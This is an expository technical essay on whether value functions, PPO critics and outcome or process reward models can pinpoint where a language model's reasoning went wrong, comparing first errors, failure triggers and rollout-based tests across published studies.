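# Can learned value functions explain where a model's output went wrong?

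## What a value function measures, and what an explanation of failure needs

Large language models write text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Developers train many of them by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a checker grades the final answer, often only as right or wrong, and training makes the choices that led to good grades more likely. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of the field, puts a typical solution to a hard competition problem at 10,000 to more than 30,000 tokens. A single grade gives little information about which of those tokens mattered. Credit assignment is the task of dividing responsibility for a final result among the tokens or steps that led to it.

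A value function takes a partial output and returns the expected final reward if a given model continues it. If outputs are graded right or wrong, this value is the probability that the final output will be right. Trained networks can estimate it at every token. A sharp drop in the estimate during an output that later fails might show where the output went wrong. If such drops reliably did so, developers could use them to debug outputs too long for anyone to read.

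### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning describes a task by its states, actions and rewards. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) describes text generation in these terms in the usual way. The state is the prompt plus every token so far, and the action is the next token. Appending that token to the state gives the next state, so transitions are deterministic. The reward is zero at every step except the last, where it is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

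Write s₀ for the prompt alone and sₜ for the prompt plus the first t tokens. Three quantities describe the model's prospects at any point:

- V(s), the value: the probability that the model, continuing from s, ends with the right answer.
- Q(s, a), the action value: the same probability once token a has followed s.
- A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), the advantage: how much better token a is than the model's average choice at s.

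Because appending a token gives one definite new state, and no reward arrives in between, Q(s, a) is simply the value of that new state. The advantage of the t-th token is therefore the change in value across it:

A(sₜ₋₁, aₜ) = V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁)

A value drop is the same quantity with its sign reversed. The value falls at a token when that token is worse than what the model would have written there on average.

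Advantages average to zero over the model's own choices at any point, a property that *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends to tasks where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. If a model makes the same mistake every time, the value is already low before the mistake, so it doesn't drop there. True values are therefore much better at locating unlucky choices than settled misconceptions. A token that the model picks with probability p can lower the value by at most (1 − p)(1 − V)/p, where V is the value just before it. For a token picked 99% of the time at a value of 0.60, the limit is 0.004.

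### A ledger that always balances

Add up the advantages along a whole output and all the intermediate values cancel. What remains is the final result minus the starting value:

A₁ + A₂ + … + A_T = R − V(s₀)

Here Aₜ is the advantage of the t-th token, T is the number of tokens and R is the final reward. On a failed output R is 0, so the drops, net of any rises, add up to the starting value. If a model starts with a 60% chance of solving a problem and fails, the net drops total 0.60, and each drop shows where the model lost some of that chance. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) divide each drop by the starting value and call the result the step's "responsibility share". The shares of a failed run sum to one, and a negative share marks a partial recovery.

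The intermediate values cancel for any sequence of numbers that starts at 0.60 and ends at 0, whether or not those values are accurate. If a network's estimates changed at all the wrong tokens, the changes would still add up to the same total. This adding-up identity makes value drops look like a division of blame, but it doesn't show that any single drop is correct.

The identity also needs another term when the environment is random, as it is when a model works as an agent that runs commands or browses websites. *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) treats the environment's randomness as the moves of an imaginary second player. The final return then equals the starting value, plus the advantages of the agent's actions (skill), plus the advantages of the environment's moves (luck). If an agent sends a sensible request and the server happens to be down, the value falls across that step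 because of luck.

### Where the scores come from

A rollout is one sampled continuation of a partial output to its end. The share of rollouts that reach the right answer is a direct estimate of the value at that point, which is the probability of success. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) stresses that the true probability stays hidden and the count of successes is only an observation of it, which varies when the sampling is repeated. The standard error can reach 0.18 with 8 rollouts and about 0.03 with 256, the number that Kazemnejad and colleagues used for their reference values. A drop in value across a token is the difference between two such estimates, so its error is larger. With 8 rollouts on either side of the token, an apparent drop of 0.25 can lie within one standard error of zero.

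Running rollouts at every token takes a lot of compute, so most systems learn an estimate instead. A critic is a network trained during reinforcement learning to predict the value at every token. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *TPPO* that every position in a response receives the same training target, the final grade. In a failed solution, a correct opening line gets a target of 0, and so does the mistake that caused the failure. A critic can learn the right values only by averaging over many responses, and nothing in its training data marks the token where the chance of success changed.

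Two other kinds of scoring model are used in the same role. An outcome reward model learns only from whether the final answer was right, and normally scores a finished output. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, usually to indicate whether the step is correct. However, many PRMs learn from rollout counts, which *SCAN* (2025) observes reflect how likely the model completing the text is to reach the right answer.

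### Three places where an output can go wrong

People who ask where a solution went wrong may be asking for the first error, the earliest step that a person or a checker judges to be false or not to follow. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test set for finding this error. Its annotators count wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misapplied concepts and missing conditions as errors. They stop at the earliest one because later steps are hard to judge. For example, if a step sets x to 2 when it should be 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but use the wrong number.

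A different answer is the failure trigger, the token or step after which the model becomes much less likely to succeed, whether or not that token or step is false. *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looks for triggers by running rollouts at successive tokens and flagging any drop in the success rate that exceeds 0.1 plus a margin for sampling noise. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) cut failed solutions by the small model Qwen3-4B at ten evenly spaced points and sampled 16 continuations from each point. In the traces it plots, success rates are high at the early cuts, then fall sharply and stay low.

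There is also the point of recognition, where a scoring model starts to show that something is wrong. It can come well after the original mistake. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the critic's value fell where the text reached a contradiction, not at the earlier mistake that led to it.

These places can be far apart, as an invented example shows. A small model has to count the positive divisors of 2,520, which it does correctly 60% of the time. The correct factorization is 2³ × 3² × 5 × 7, and adding one to each exponent and multiplying the results gives the right count, 48. The table shows the true value after each step of one failed attempt, beside a slow critic's estimate.

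| Step | What the model writes | True value | Drop | Slow critic | Critic's drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (prompt only) | 0.60 | | 0.60 | |
| 1 | Plans to factor 2,520 and use the exponents | 0.62 | −0.02 | 0.62 | −0.02 |
| 2 | Factors it as 2² × 3² × 5 × 7, which is false | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| 3 | Goes straight on: the count is 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 4 | Multiplies this out to 36 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
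| 5 | Remarks that 8 divides 2,520, which does not fit, and lets it pass | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 6 | Answers 36 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 |

The first error is step 2, but the value barely moves there because this model usually multiplies its factors back together, gets 1,260 instead of 2,520, and fixes the mistake. Suppose it does this 80% of the time and then succeeds 65% of the time, and that it succeeds 15% of the time without the check. The value after step 2 is then 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.55. In this run the model skipped the check. Step 3 is the failure trigger, with a drop of 0.40 out of a total of 0.60, even though its reasoning follows from the line above it. The slow critic's drops have the same total, but most of the loss falls on step 5, where the problem becomes visible in the text.

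Real outputs can also contain an error and still reach the right answer. Among solutions with correct final answers, Zheng and colleagues found at least one false step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH set. *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning* (2026) reports that when models continued from points at which their current answer was wrong, a Qwen3 model recovered in 26.6% of cases and a DeepSeek model in 18.9%. Ko and colleagues describe a solution in which the estimated value dropped sharply twice, neither time at the actual arithmetic mistake. The model later corrected itself and finished with the right answer.

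### The same step under a different model

The values in the table are specific to one model, and another model would produce different values for the same text. In the table, the largest drop is at step 3. For a stronger model that always recomputes the factorization before it answers, the value would stay close to 1 through step 5, and nearly all the loss would come at step 6, which gives 36 as the answer. For a model that never checks anything, the value would collapse at step 2, where the slip occurs.

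Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) encountered this in *Rewarding Progress* while designing rewards for individual steps. They call the model that continues the text the "prover". A prover strong enough to succeed from any point gives nearly the same value before and after every step, and so does one so weak that it always fails. In both cases, the values don't distinguish good steps from bad ones. They recommend a prover whose values separate the steps of the model in training but still broadly agree with that model about which steps help. That is sensible for improving training, but someone who wants to explain a failure has less freedom, because the choice of prover determines which step is blamed.

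This dependence on the prover is a defect for some purposes but not others. A score that changes with the prover cannot be a pure measure of which step is false, because a step's truth does not depend on the prover. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, criticize rollout labels on these grounds, since the completing model may reach a right answer from a wrong step or a wrong answer from a right one. Shen and colleagues want the dependence because they are asking where a particular agent, with a given number of steps left in its budget, lost the task, and other models' prospects are irrelevant to that question.

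### Four tests of a claim about location

Getting from a score to an explanation requires evidence. Researchers have gathered four kinds, which differ in strength and, more importantly, in which of the three places they concern.

A critic is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Among all partial outputs that it scores at 0.7, about 70% should lead to correct final outputs. Calibration tests the level of a score, but it doesn't show whether the score identifies any of the three places, because a score can be right on average at every level and still change at the wrong tokens.

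Testing whether a critic gets the direction of change right comes closer to testing whether it can find the failure trigger. The test uses rollouts to measure whether the value rose or fell between two points in an output, then checks whether the critic's estimate moved the same way. Guessing would be right half the time. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the measured value fell by 0.992 across the false claim that an equation has only one solution, while the critic's estimate rose by 0.036. The test relates only loosely to the failure trigger, because a critic can get every sign right and still rank the drops in the wrong order. Noise is also a problem, because the measured sign is nearly random when the true change is close to zero, and Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most reasoning steps hardly change the chance of success.

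To test whether a score locates the first error, a person or another model marks the earliest false step, and the experimenter checks whether the score falls there. The same comparison can reveal a point of recognition if the score regularly falls some steps after the label. Human annotators often disagree about where the first error is. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues sent each solution to three annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics, added up to two more when they disagreed, and still discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three answers matched. Among the erroneous Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three annotators had agreed on only 47.8%. A score can also fail this test even when it correctly estimates the chance of success. In the divisor problem, perfect values would point to step 3, but the label is at step 2. When Shen and colleagues measured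 success rates before and after the steps that AI judges had marked as an agent's first mistake, they found no drop for about two thirds of the labels.

The remaining test is intervention, which means cutting the output just before the named token, letting the model continue many times, and comparing the results with continuations that keep the token. If success rates differ, the token changed this model's chance of success. This is how to test for a failure trigger, and it is the only one of the four tests that can establish a faithful attribution, meaning one that names what made the difference, as shown by changing it and observing the result. For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school problems, Ko and colleagues report a success rate of 0.60 when the model resampled from just before the first flagged token and 0.23 when it had to keep that token. They drew new continuations for this comparison.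 When a token is chosen for its large measured drop, part of that drop is due to luck, and reusing the same rollouts would count the luck twice.

Some experiments look like interventions but provide weaker evidence. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) counts a failure as locally recoverable if at least one of several continuations from the last valid segment reaches the right answer. That shows the problem was still solvable at that point, but without matching continuations from after the next segment, it does not show that this segment caused the failure.

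Interventions are unusually easy with text because feeding a partial output back to the model restores the visible state. According to Zhang's survey, comparing two branches supports a causal claim only if both start from the same effective state and share everything downstream, including the continuing model and the grader. Feeding text back does not quite restore the model's internal state, and it does not restore an agent's files or web pages at all. The survey classes critics and PRMs as predictive proxies until someone has checked them against interventions or measured continuations.

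Zhang also requires the experimenter to specify what replaces the named token, and the divisor problem shows why this matters. Resampling from just before step 3 compares that step with the model's usual behavior, which is to check the factors, and attributes a drop of 0.40 in the chance of success to skipping the check. But if someone corrects the factorization in step 2 and the model still skips the check, the chance of success is about 0.65 instead of 0.15, because skipping the check does no harm when the factors are right. By that comparison, the error in step 2 lowered the chance of success by 0.50. The failure required both steps, but attributing it by drops in value assigns most of their joint effect to whichever came second.

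## The 2021 verifier that scored every token

The claim that token-by-token values make a model interpretable dates from 2021, when language models still often failed at grade-school arithmetic. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. They had a model attempt each problem many times and trained a second model, the verifier, to choose among the attempts.

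### One label copied to every token

They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model, the generator, on the training problems. They then sampled 100 solutions to each problem and labeled each solution 1 if its final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The verifier started as a copy of the generator. A small "scalar head", with one multiplier and one offset, turned its output for a reserved vocabulary item into a score at each token. Training reduced the squared difference between each token's score and the solution's label, which was the same at every token.

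The training loss excluded the question's tokens, so the verifier never learned to score the prompt alone. That score is the starting value from which the drops on a failed solution should be measured.

At test time, Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each new problem and returned the one the verifier scored highest. With the full training set, a generator and verifier of 6 billion parameters each did slightly better than a fine-tuned model of 175 billion parameters.

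"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" also tested a verifier that gave only one score, at the end of the solution. The token-level verifier learned more slowly, since predicting an outcome from a fragment is harder, but it eventually outperformed the solution-level verifier, which soon began to overfit. The paper suggests that scoring every token encouraged the verifier to judge the reasoning throughout instead of memorizing final answers.

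Another of their experiments weakens that explanation. When they trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network to reduce overfitting, the solution-level verifier did about as well as the token-level one. The extra targets may simply have made memorizing harder. They also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse, and inferred that verifiers may often rely on "relatively coarse heuristics".

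### Five colored solutions

In an appendix, Cobbe and colleagues write that token-level verifiers "become immediately interpretable" because one can color each token by its score, green for high and red for low. They show five colored solutions from a 175-billion-parameter generator and verifier, and say they cherry-picked the examples.

The first solution is correct, and its score starts out uncertain and rises. The authors attribute this to the large share of wrong solutions in the training data. A good forecast would do the same, since most attempts fail and the opening words reveal little about whether this one will succeed. A low score at the start therefore reflects the generator's failure rate and doesn't mean those words are wrong.

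The second solution is also correct but gets a low score. The authors suggest that the verifier may have confused "4 times" with "4 potatoes" in the problem. They could have tested this by rewording the problem and scoring the same solution again. The colors showed the low score, but the explanation came from people reading the text.

In the third case, the answer is right but the reasoning is faulty, and the verifier gives it a low score. Cobbe and colleagues count this as a false negative but also say the verifier was correct to score it low. Both descriptions make sense, but by different standards. Once the model has written the right answer, the expected reward is 1, so a low score is a bad estimate of value. A low score is good only if it is meant to measure the quality of the reasoning, which the verifier wasn't trained to predict.

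The fourth solution is the best evidence for the claim. It begins well, and its score gradually declines. The score is very low after the solution gives the amount spent as $64 instead of 64 + 16 + 8 = $88. This looks like a value drop at a first error, but some of the decline came before the clear mistake. Failure may already have become more likely, or the early decline may have been noise. Rollouts from successive points would have distinguished the two, but all 100 samples per problem began from the question.

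The second step of the last solution subtracts 400 from the price of the wrong jewel, but the verifier accepts the solution as correct. Anyone using the colors to find the error would have missed it.

Five hand-picked cases cannot show how often a drop marks a mistake. The authors' stated aim was also to understand how the verifier judges solutions, which is a narrower question than why the generator failed. Even for that purpose, the colors show only the verifier's outputs at successive points, not which features of the text produced them.

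The reading was more natural in 2021 than it is today because Cobbe and colleagues assumed that a model generating text token by token cannot correct its own errors. On that assumption, a solution that goes off course soon becomes unrecoverable, so the first error would also be the failure trigger, and one score could locate both. The assumption was reasonable for short GPT-3 solutions, but later models sometimes recover from their errors.

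*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) later makes the same claim with similar evidence. Nikulkov trains a reward model with extra loss terms that pull the score at each token toward the final score. In the paper's illustration, a response listing the first ten Fibonacci numbers has 10 where 8 should be. The score falls sharply at the wrong number, then partly recovers. In a larger test, the model saw only the first half of two responses and picked the better one up to 88.9% of the time. This tests the level of the score midway through a response, but not whether the score changes in the right place. Nikulkov also cautions that the score is an expected outcome, not a measure of the quality of the text so far.

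### Agreement with step labels

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind made the first measurement a year after the colored samples, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They trained outcome reward models on GSM8K in much the same way, but with a 70-billion-parameter model and one prediction per step. They also asked people to mark the first major mistake in each solution, defined as either an incorrect statement or a step the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution. This definition covers both a first error and a point of no return, so the labels don't distinguish between them. Steps before the mark counted as correct, and every step from the mark onward as incorrect.

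On 162 solutions with 913 steps, the outcome-trained model's predictions agreed with the step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the outcome labels, the kind it had learned from. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognizing a correct step is easier to learn than working out the final answer internally. A second result supports their explanation. Among solutions with right answers, 11.4% contained a bad step when chosen by majority vote, compared with 4.4% when chosen using the reward model.

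Part of the gap between 85% and 77% could come from how the labels work. Suppose a five-step solution has its first mistake at step 4. The outcome labels are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and the step labels are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. Nobody who has seen only step 1 can know that step 4 will be wrong. A score that stays above one half until the mistake, then falls below it, matches all five step labels but only two outcome labels. A sensible forecast can therefore agree better with the step labels even if the model has learned nothing about the correctness of steps beyond its effect on the outcome.

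The choice of problems makes the model's high agreement with the step labels hard to interpret. Uesato and colleagues collected step labels only for problems on which the generator's most common answer was wrong, and report using the same procedure for the test solutions. The generator must therefore have solved each of those problems less than half the time. A perfect forecast of its success would have started below one half and disagreed with the labels on many correct early steps. The high agreement could mean that the model was checking steps, or that its predictions didn't reflect how hard these problems were for the generator. Measuring the generator's success rate from each step could have shown which explanation was right.

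They did run a helpful check on the last step alone. At that step, the two kinds of label differ only when a right answer follows flawed reasoning, so the unpredictability of early steps no longer matters. The pattern was similar, but the check involves few cases. A gap of eight percentage points among 162 solutions would be a net difference of about 13 solutions.

Agreement averaged over steps is also a weak test of localization. At 85% agreement, about 137 of the 913 predictions were wrong, an average of 0.85 per solution. A single false alarm on an early step puts the error in the wrong place. The agreement rates do not show how often the first low score fell on the step the annotators marked.

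*GLoRe* (Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea again with Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Its outcome-trained models classified 73% to 74% of steps correctly on GSM8K and 77% to 85% on SVAMP, an easier set. These figures are not directly comparable with DeepMind's 85%, because *GLoRe* labeled a step as good if at least one of eight continuations from it reached the right answer.

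Their diagnosis is more useful than the comparison. They write that outcome-trained models tend to "hallucinate error steps" where they predict the generator will fail. If the generator is bad at division, the score on a division problem can be low before the solution has begun. That low score is right as a forecast, but anyone who reads it as a sign of an error will blame a correct step.

### When wrong reasoning reaches the right answer

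Getting the right answer tends to go with getting the steps right on GSM8K, because its solutions are short, each step is simple arithmetic, and the answers are integers that are hard to reach by accident. A false step usually makes the final answer wrong, so predicting that a solution contains a mistake is nearly the same as predicting that it will fail. Uesato and colleagues gave this as a reason not to generalize from GSM8K, and expected outcomes and steps to agree less in other domains.

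Flawed solutions reach the right answer more often when the mathematics is harder. Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench with equal numbers of right and wrong final answers in each of its four parts. Their counts imply that 7 of 207 flawed GSM8K solutions (3%) reached the right answer, compared with 259 of 759 (34%) for the olympiad-level Omni-MATH problems. A model trained on outcomes from a mix like the Omni-MATH one would receive a target of 1 at every token of about a third of the flawed solutions.

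*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes how this happens. In one example, a solution finds x = −5 when x is 5, but the question asks only for the absolute value. In others, unsound methods happen to give the correct number, or the correct expression suddenly appears after a series of invalid steps. In the first example, a perfect value function's output should barely change at the false step, because the mistake doesn't affect the final answer.

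Some evidence suggests that such cases also damage training. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained small outcome reward models on the same solutions to competition problems from MATH, a harder dataset. One model learned from automatic checks of the final answer. Another learned from a large process reward model's labels for whole solutions, which could reject a right answer reached by bad reasoning. The second model was noticeably better at choosing solutions with right answers.

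So the 2022 result should not carry over to problems where bad reasoning often reaches the right answer. An outcome-trained model that matched step labels on those problems would wrongly predict failure for many solutions. Later results are consistent with this. On ProcessBench, which scores models out of 100 for finding the first error, Nikulkov's model scored 68.9 on GSM8K but 28.3 on Omni-MATH.

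### The same scores as forecasts

By 2023, another group had stopped treating the difference between value and correctness as a flaw. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, kept the 2021 training recipe but read the scores as predictions of success. They also gave a short argument for this reading. Suppose n sampled solutions pass through the same partial solution, and their labels are y₁ to yₙ. The score v that minimizes the total squared error

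(v − y₁)² + (v − y₂)² + … + (v − yₙ)²

is the average of the labels. That average is the share of solutions that ended right, which is also what rollouts estimate.

The argument identifies the ideal target but doesn't guarantee that a trained network reaches it. With 100 samples per problem, few solutions share more than their opening words. When a partial solution occurs only once, the average is its single label, 0 or 1. A better estimate requires the network to generalize across similar texts, which the argument does not cover.

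Yu and colleagues used the scores to guide a search. At each step the generator proposed several continuations, and the search kept the highest-scoring ones for the generator to continue from. They tested it on GSM8K and on the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In this game, a correct step can make it impossible to win. Given 6, 6, 6 and 6, a player can win by adding them all. The opening move 6 ÷ 6 = 1 is true and legal, but it leaves 1, 6 and 6, which cannot make 24, so the value drops to zero even though the solution contains no error.

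For the Game of 24, Yu and colleagues compared labels for whether a step was correct with labels for whether it was also helpful toward the answer. The two agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 98.6% on GSM8K. In a search that kept only the best of 20 candidates at each step, a model trained on outcomes solved 76.7% of the games, while a model trained only on step correctness solved 6.0%. The generator solved 11% without search.

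Researchers still use value models this way. *KARL* (2026) steers a search agent with a small model that predicts success from any token. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) scores blocks of text, partly because an imperfect value model's errors might compound if it were used at every token.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, later checked the forecasts against rollouts. Guided search beat plain repeated sampling when each produced one solution. With 32 solutions each on MATH, its solve rate was about 20 percentage points lower, counting a problem as solved if any solution was right. The main cause was the value model's poor ranking of partial solutions, which in 77% to 89% of failed searches at some point led the search to discard every one that could still reach the right answer.

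Even a perfect ranking of candidates would not have shown that drops in score within a single solution mark errors. A search compares rival continuations at the same step, so any bias they all share cancels out. If every candidate began a division at the same step and the value model lowered each score by 0.3, the search would still keep the right candidates. But someone reading one failed solution would see a sharp drop at the division and blame a harmless step.

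## Critics trained alongside the model they score

Guided search only needs value estimates to rank competing continuations reasonably well. Reinforcement learning is more demanding because it uses the estimates to compare points within a single response. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trains two networks together. One writes the responses, and the other, the critic, estimates the value after every token. PPO uses these estimates to decide which tokens to make more likely. The correct values also change during training, because as the model improves, it will recover from partial outputs that previously led it to fail.

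### One grade for every token

Developers usually build the critic by copying the model and replacing the part that picks the next token with one that outputs a single number. In each round, the model writes a batch of responses and a checker grades them. Training then adjusts the critic to reduce the average of (V̂(sₜ) − R)² over all tokens in the batch, where V̂(sₜ) is the critic's estimate at token t and R is the response's grade, which is the same at every token.

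Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, show what this loss does to a single response. Write v₁ to v_T for the critic's estimates along it and v̄ for their average. The loss splits into two parts:

(1/T) Σ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (vₜ − v̄)²

The first part of the loss is small when the average estimate is close to the grade. The second is the variance of the estimates within the response, so any change in the estimates adds to the loss, even when the change is correct.

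In the divisor problem, the true values along the failed attempt are 0.60, 0.62, 0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.05 and 0. Their mean squared error against the grade of 0 is 0.156. A critic that gave 0.30 throughout, roughly their average, would have a loss of only 0.09 on that attempt. Over enough attempts, the true values still have the lower average loss, because 0.30 is a poor forecast for the many successful attempts that start the same way. But few attempts share more than their opening words, so the critic gets little data to counter the tendency to predict a constant value.

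Li and colleagues identify a second cause: the critic's internal representations of neighboring partial outputs, which differ by one token, are nearly identical, so an update to one value estimate also shifts the estimates next to it. In their PPO run with the small model Qwen3-4B-Base, values measured by rollouts often changed sharply between neighboring points while the critic's estimates barely changed. As training went on, the critic got better at telling successful responses from failed ones, but its estimates varied less within each response. Li and colleagues found the same smoothing in a maze game where they could compare the critic's estimates with the true values. With the training settings held constant, larger mazes produced smoother and less accurate estimates.

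Applying the loss at only three widely spaced tokens per response reduced the critic's squared error by 36% at the point 30% of the way through, 11% at 60% and 21% at 90%, but most of the error remained.

PPO also has a setting, λ, that controls how much the credit for a token depends on the critic. At λ = 0, the credit is the critic's estimate of the change in value across the token. At λ = 1, it is R − V̂(sₜ₋₁), the final grade minus the critic's estimate just before the token. Kazemnejad and colleagues tried settings from 0.95 to 1 and found that 1 worked best. *Le Critique* (2026) advises against lower settings in general because they bring the critic's errors into training. Developers thus tend to avoid relying on the critic's estimates of change across each token, but someone looking for the source of a failure would have to use them.

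### The first audit against rollouts

In 2024, Kazemnejad and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of a PPO critic's predictions with measured values. They trained DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, split its solutions into steps of about a sentence, and ran 256 rollouts at each step.

The critic that Kazemnejad and colleagues tested did well on the usual measure, explained variance, which is the share of the variation in true values that a critic's estimates account for. It scored between 0.7 and 0.9 across their tasks. It did much worse on other measures. At best, about 65% of its values were within 0.05 of the reference. When the researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same point, the critic picked the best one close to one time in five for most of training, which is the rate expected by chance. Its error also grew as the solution went on, even though the result gets easier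 to predict as less remains to be written. They suspect that the critic had memorized the openings of solutions and generalized poorly to the more varied text that follows.

The 65% figure probably makes the critic look better than it is. The audit also estimated values from only nine rollouts, and 70% to 90% of those estimates were within 0.05 of the reference. An estimate from nine rollouts can't be that close to a true value of 0.5, because the nearest possible results are 4/9 and 5/9. Most of the steps must therefore have had values very near 0 or 1, where a critic can be accurate without tracking changes in value. The ranking test is harder to discount, because the nine-rollout estimates usually found the best of the five steps, so the candidates did differ enough to rank.

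Explained variance can still be high because it combines differences between problems with changes during a response. Suppose 80% of the variation in value comes from some problems being easier than others. A critic that outputs each problem's average success rate at every token would then have an explained variance of 0.80, even though its estimate never changes during a response.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, found critics close to this extreme. They froze a small Qwen model, trained a critic on its solutions, and tested the critic on about 5,000 partial solutions to math problems. On solutions it had not seen, the critic's average error was 0.161, compared with 0.164 for predicting the problem's average reward at every token. Its error was 0.152 when it was tested on the same solutions it had trained on. Each reference value was estimated from 20 rollouts, so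 part of every error is noise. But a simple method that pooled attempts containing the same numbers had an error of 0.136, so the critic had room to improve.

Most steps hardly change the value, but a few change it sharply. In one of Kazemnejad and colleagues' worked examples, f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x, and the problem asks for g(4). The model should look for the x that makes f(x) equal 4, but it proposes to work out f(x) when x is 4, and the value falls by 0.6 at that clause. The first false equation comes three steps later and does not lower the value, because the attempt has already failed by then.

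In another of their examples, a model rewriting (4 + 3c)/7 + 2 as a single fraction correctly turns the 2 into 14/7, but the measured value falls by 0.3. It rises by 0.4 at the next step, which is also routine. The training runs used nine rollouts per step. If these values were measured the same way, the standard error of each change could be as large as 0.24, so both of these smaller changes could be noise.

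### How a good fit can hide useless differences

Suppose the critic's error at each token has a standard deviation of s, and the errors at neighboring tokens have a correlation of r. A value drop is the difference between two estimates, so the variance of its error is s² + s² − 2rs². Its spread is the square root of that:

s√(2(1 − r))

With s = 0.05 and r = 0.9, the spread is about 0.022. That is larger than most true changes at a single token, and more than five times the 0.004 limit worked out earlier for a token the model was almost certain to pick. Yet this critic would look excellent by the usual measure, explained variance, which would be 0.97 if true values had a standard deviation of 0.30.

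Long responses make the problem worse because they offer more chances for a large false drop. If the errors are normally distributed, the largest false drop in 1,000 tokens will typically be about 0.07. A true drop of 0.40 would stand out from these errors, but one of 0.05 would not. A critic with an explained variance of 0.80, in the middle of the range that Kazemnejad and colleagues reported, would have s of about 0.13. With the same correlation, its largest false drop would be about 0.19.

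These figures assume that the critic's errors are unrelated to the true changes, which is generous to the critic. If a critic's estimates are flattened, they are too low before a sharp fall and too high after it. Both errors shrink the estimated drop, and they shrink it most where the true drop is largest. The critic can therefore miss even a collapse in the chance of success that should be easy to see above random error.

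Comparing the critic's estimates at points further apart can help, since the true value usually changes more between them. In *Trust the Critic More*, Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026) assign credit to chunks of 10,000 tokens. They also show the critic a successful earlier solution when one exists, and use the critic's estimates only on problems where it has proved accurate enough. That may be a sensible way to train a model, but a chunk that size can be longer than an entire solution, so it gives someone debugging a failure very little information about where to look.

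### Which way the value moved

A critic that misjudges the size of changes in value could still be useful if it gets their direction right. Wang and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with Qwen3-8B-Base. They took 512 responses at each of five training stages, marked nine points in each response from 10% to 90% of its length, and ran 128 rollouts from every point. They checked whether the critic's estimate moved in the same direction as the measured value between neighboring points.

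It did so 50.34% of the time at the first stage and 45.91% at the last. The fall of 0.992 that the critic scored as a slight rise came in a response that concluded from sin²x = 0 that x = 0 is the only solution, although other multiples of π also solve it. In another example, the value rose by 0.430 across a correct step in a counting problem, but the critic's estimate fell.

A critic with no information can score below 50%, so the late score of 45.91% does not mean that reversing the critic would give a useful signal. For example, if an uninformed critic's estimates drift steadily upward, its score will be the share of intervals on which the true value rose, which can be less than half.

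Noise in the rollouts also limits the test. Near a value of 0.5, the difference between two estimates from 128 rollouts each has a standard error of about 0.06. If the true change is 0.02, the measured change will have the wrong sign more than a third of the time, and the test will mark a perfect critic wrong in those cases. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only measured changes larger than one standard error. For the PPO critic, this restriction kept 40% of the intervals at the first stage and 33% at the last.

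Random errors in the reference pull every score toward 50%. If a quarter of the measured directions were wrong, a critic that was right 70% of the time would score 60%. Noise can therefore hide some of a critic's skill, but a score of 50% would still mean the critic had none. The test also covers only net movement over a tenth of a response, which can be hundreds of tokens, so it is easier than finding a particular token.

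### Adding up evidence

Wang and colleagues redesigned the critic around an identity that follows from Bayes' rule. Let V be the value just before a token. Let p₁ be the probability of that token among continuations that end right, and p₀ its probability among continuations that end wrong. Once the model has written the token, the chance of success is

V′ = V p₁ / (V p₁ + (1 − V) p₀)

The chance of failure, 1 − V′, has the same denominator, with (1 − V) p₀ on top. Dividing one by the other cancels the denominator and leaves the odds of success:

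V′/(1 − V′) = V/(1 − V) × p₁/p₀

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log-odds after the token = log-odds before it + log(p₁/p₀)

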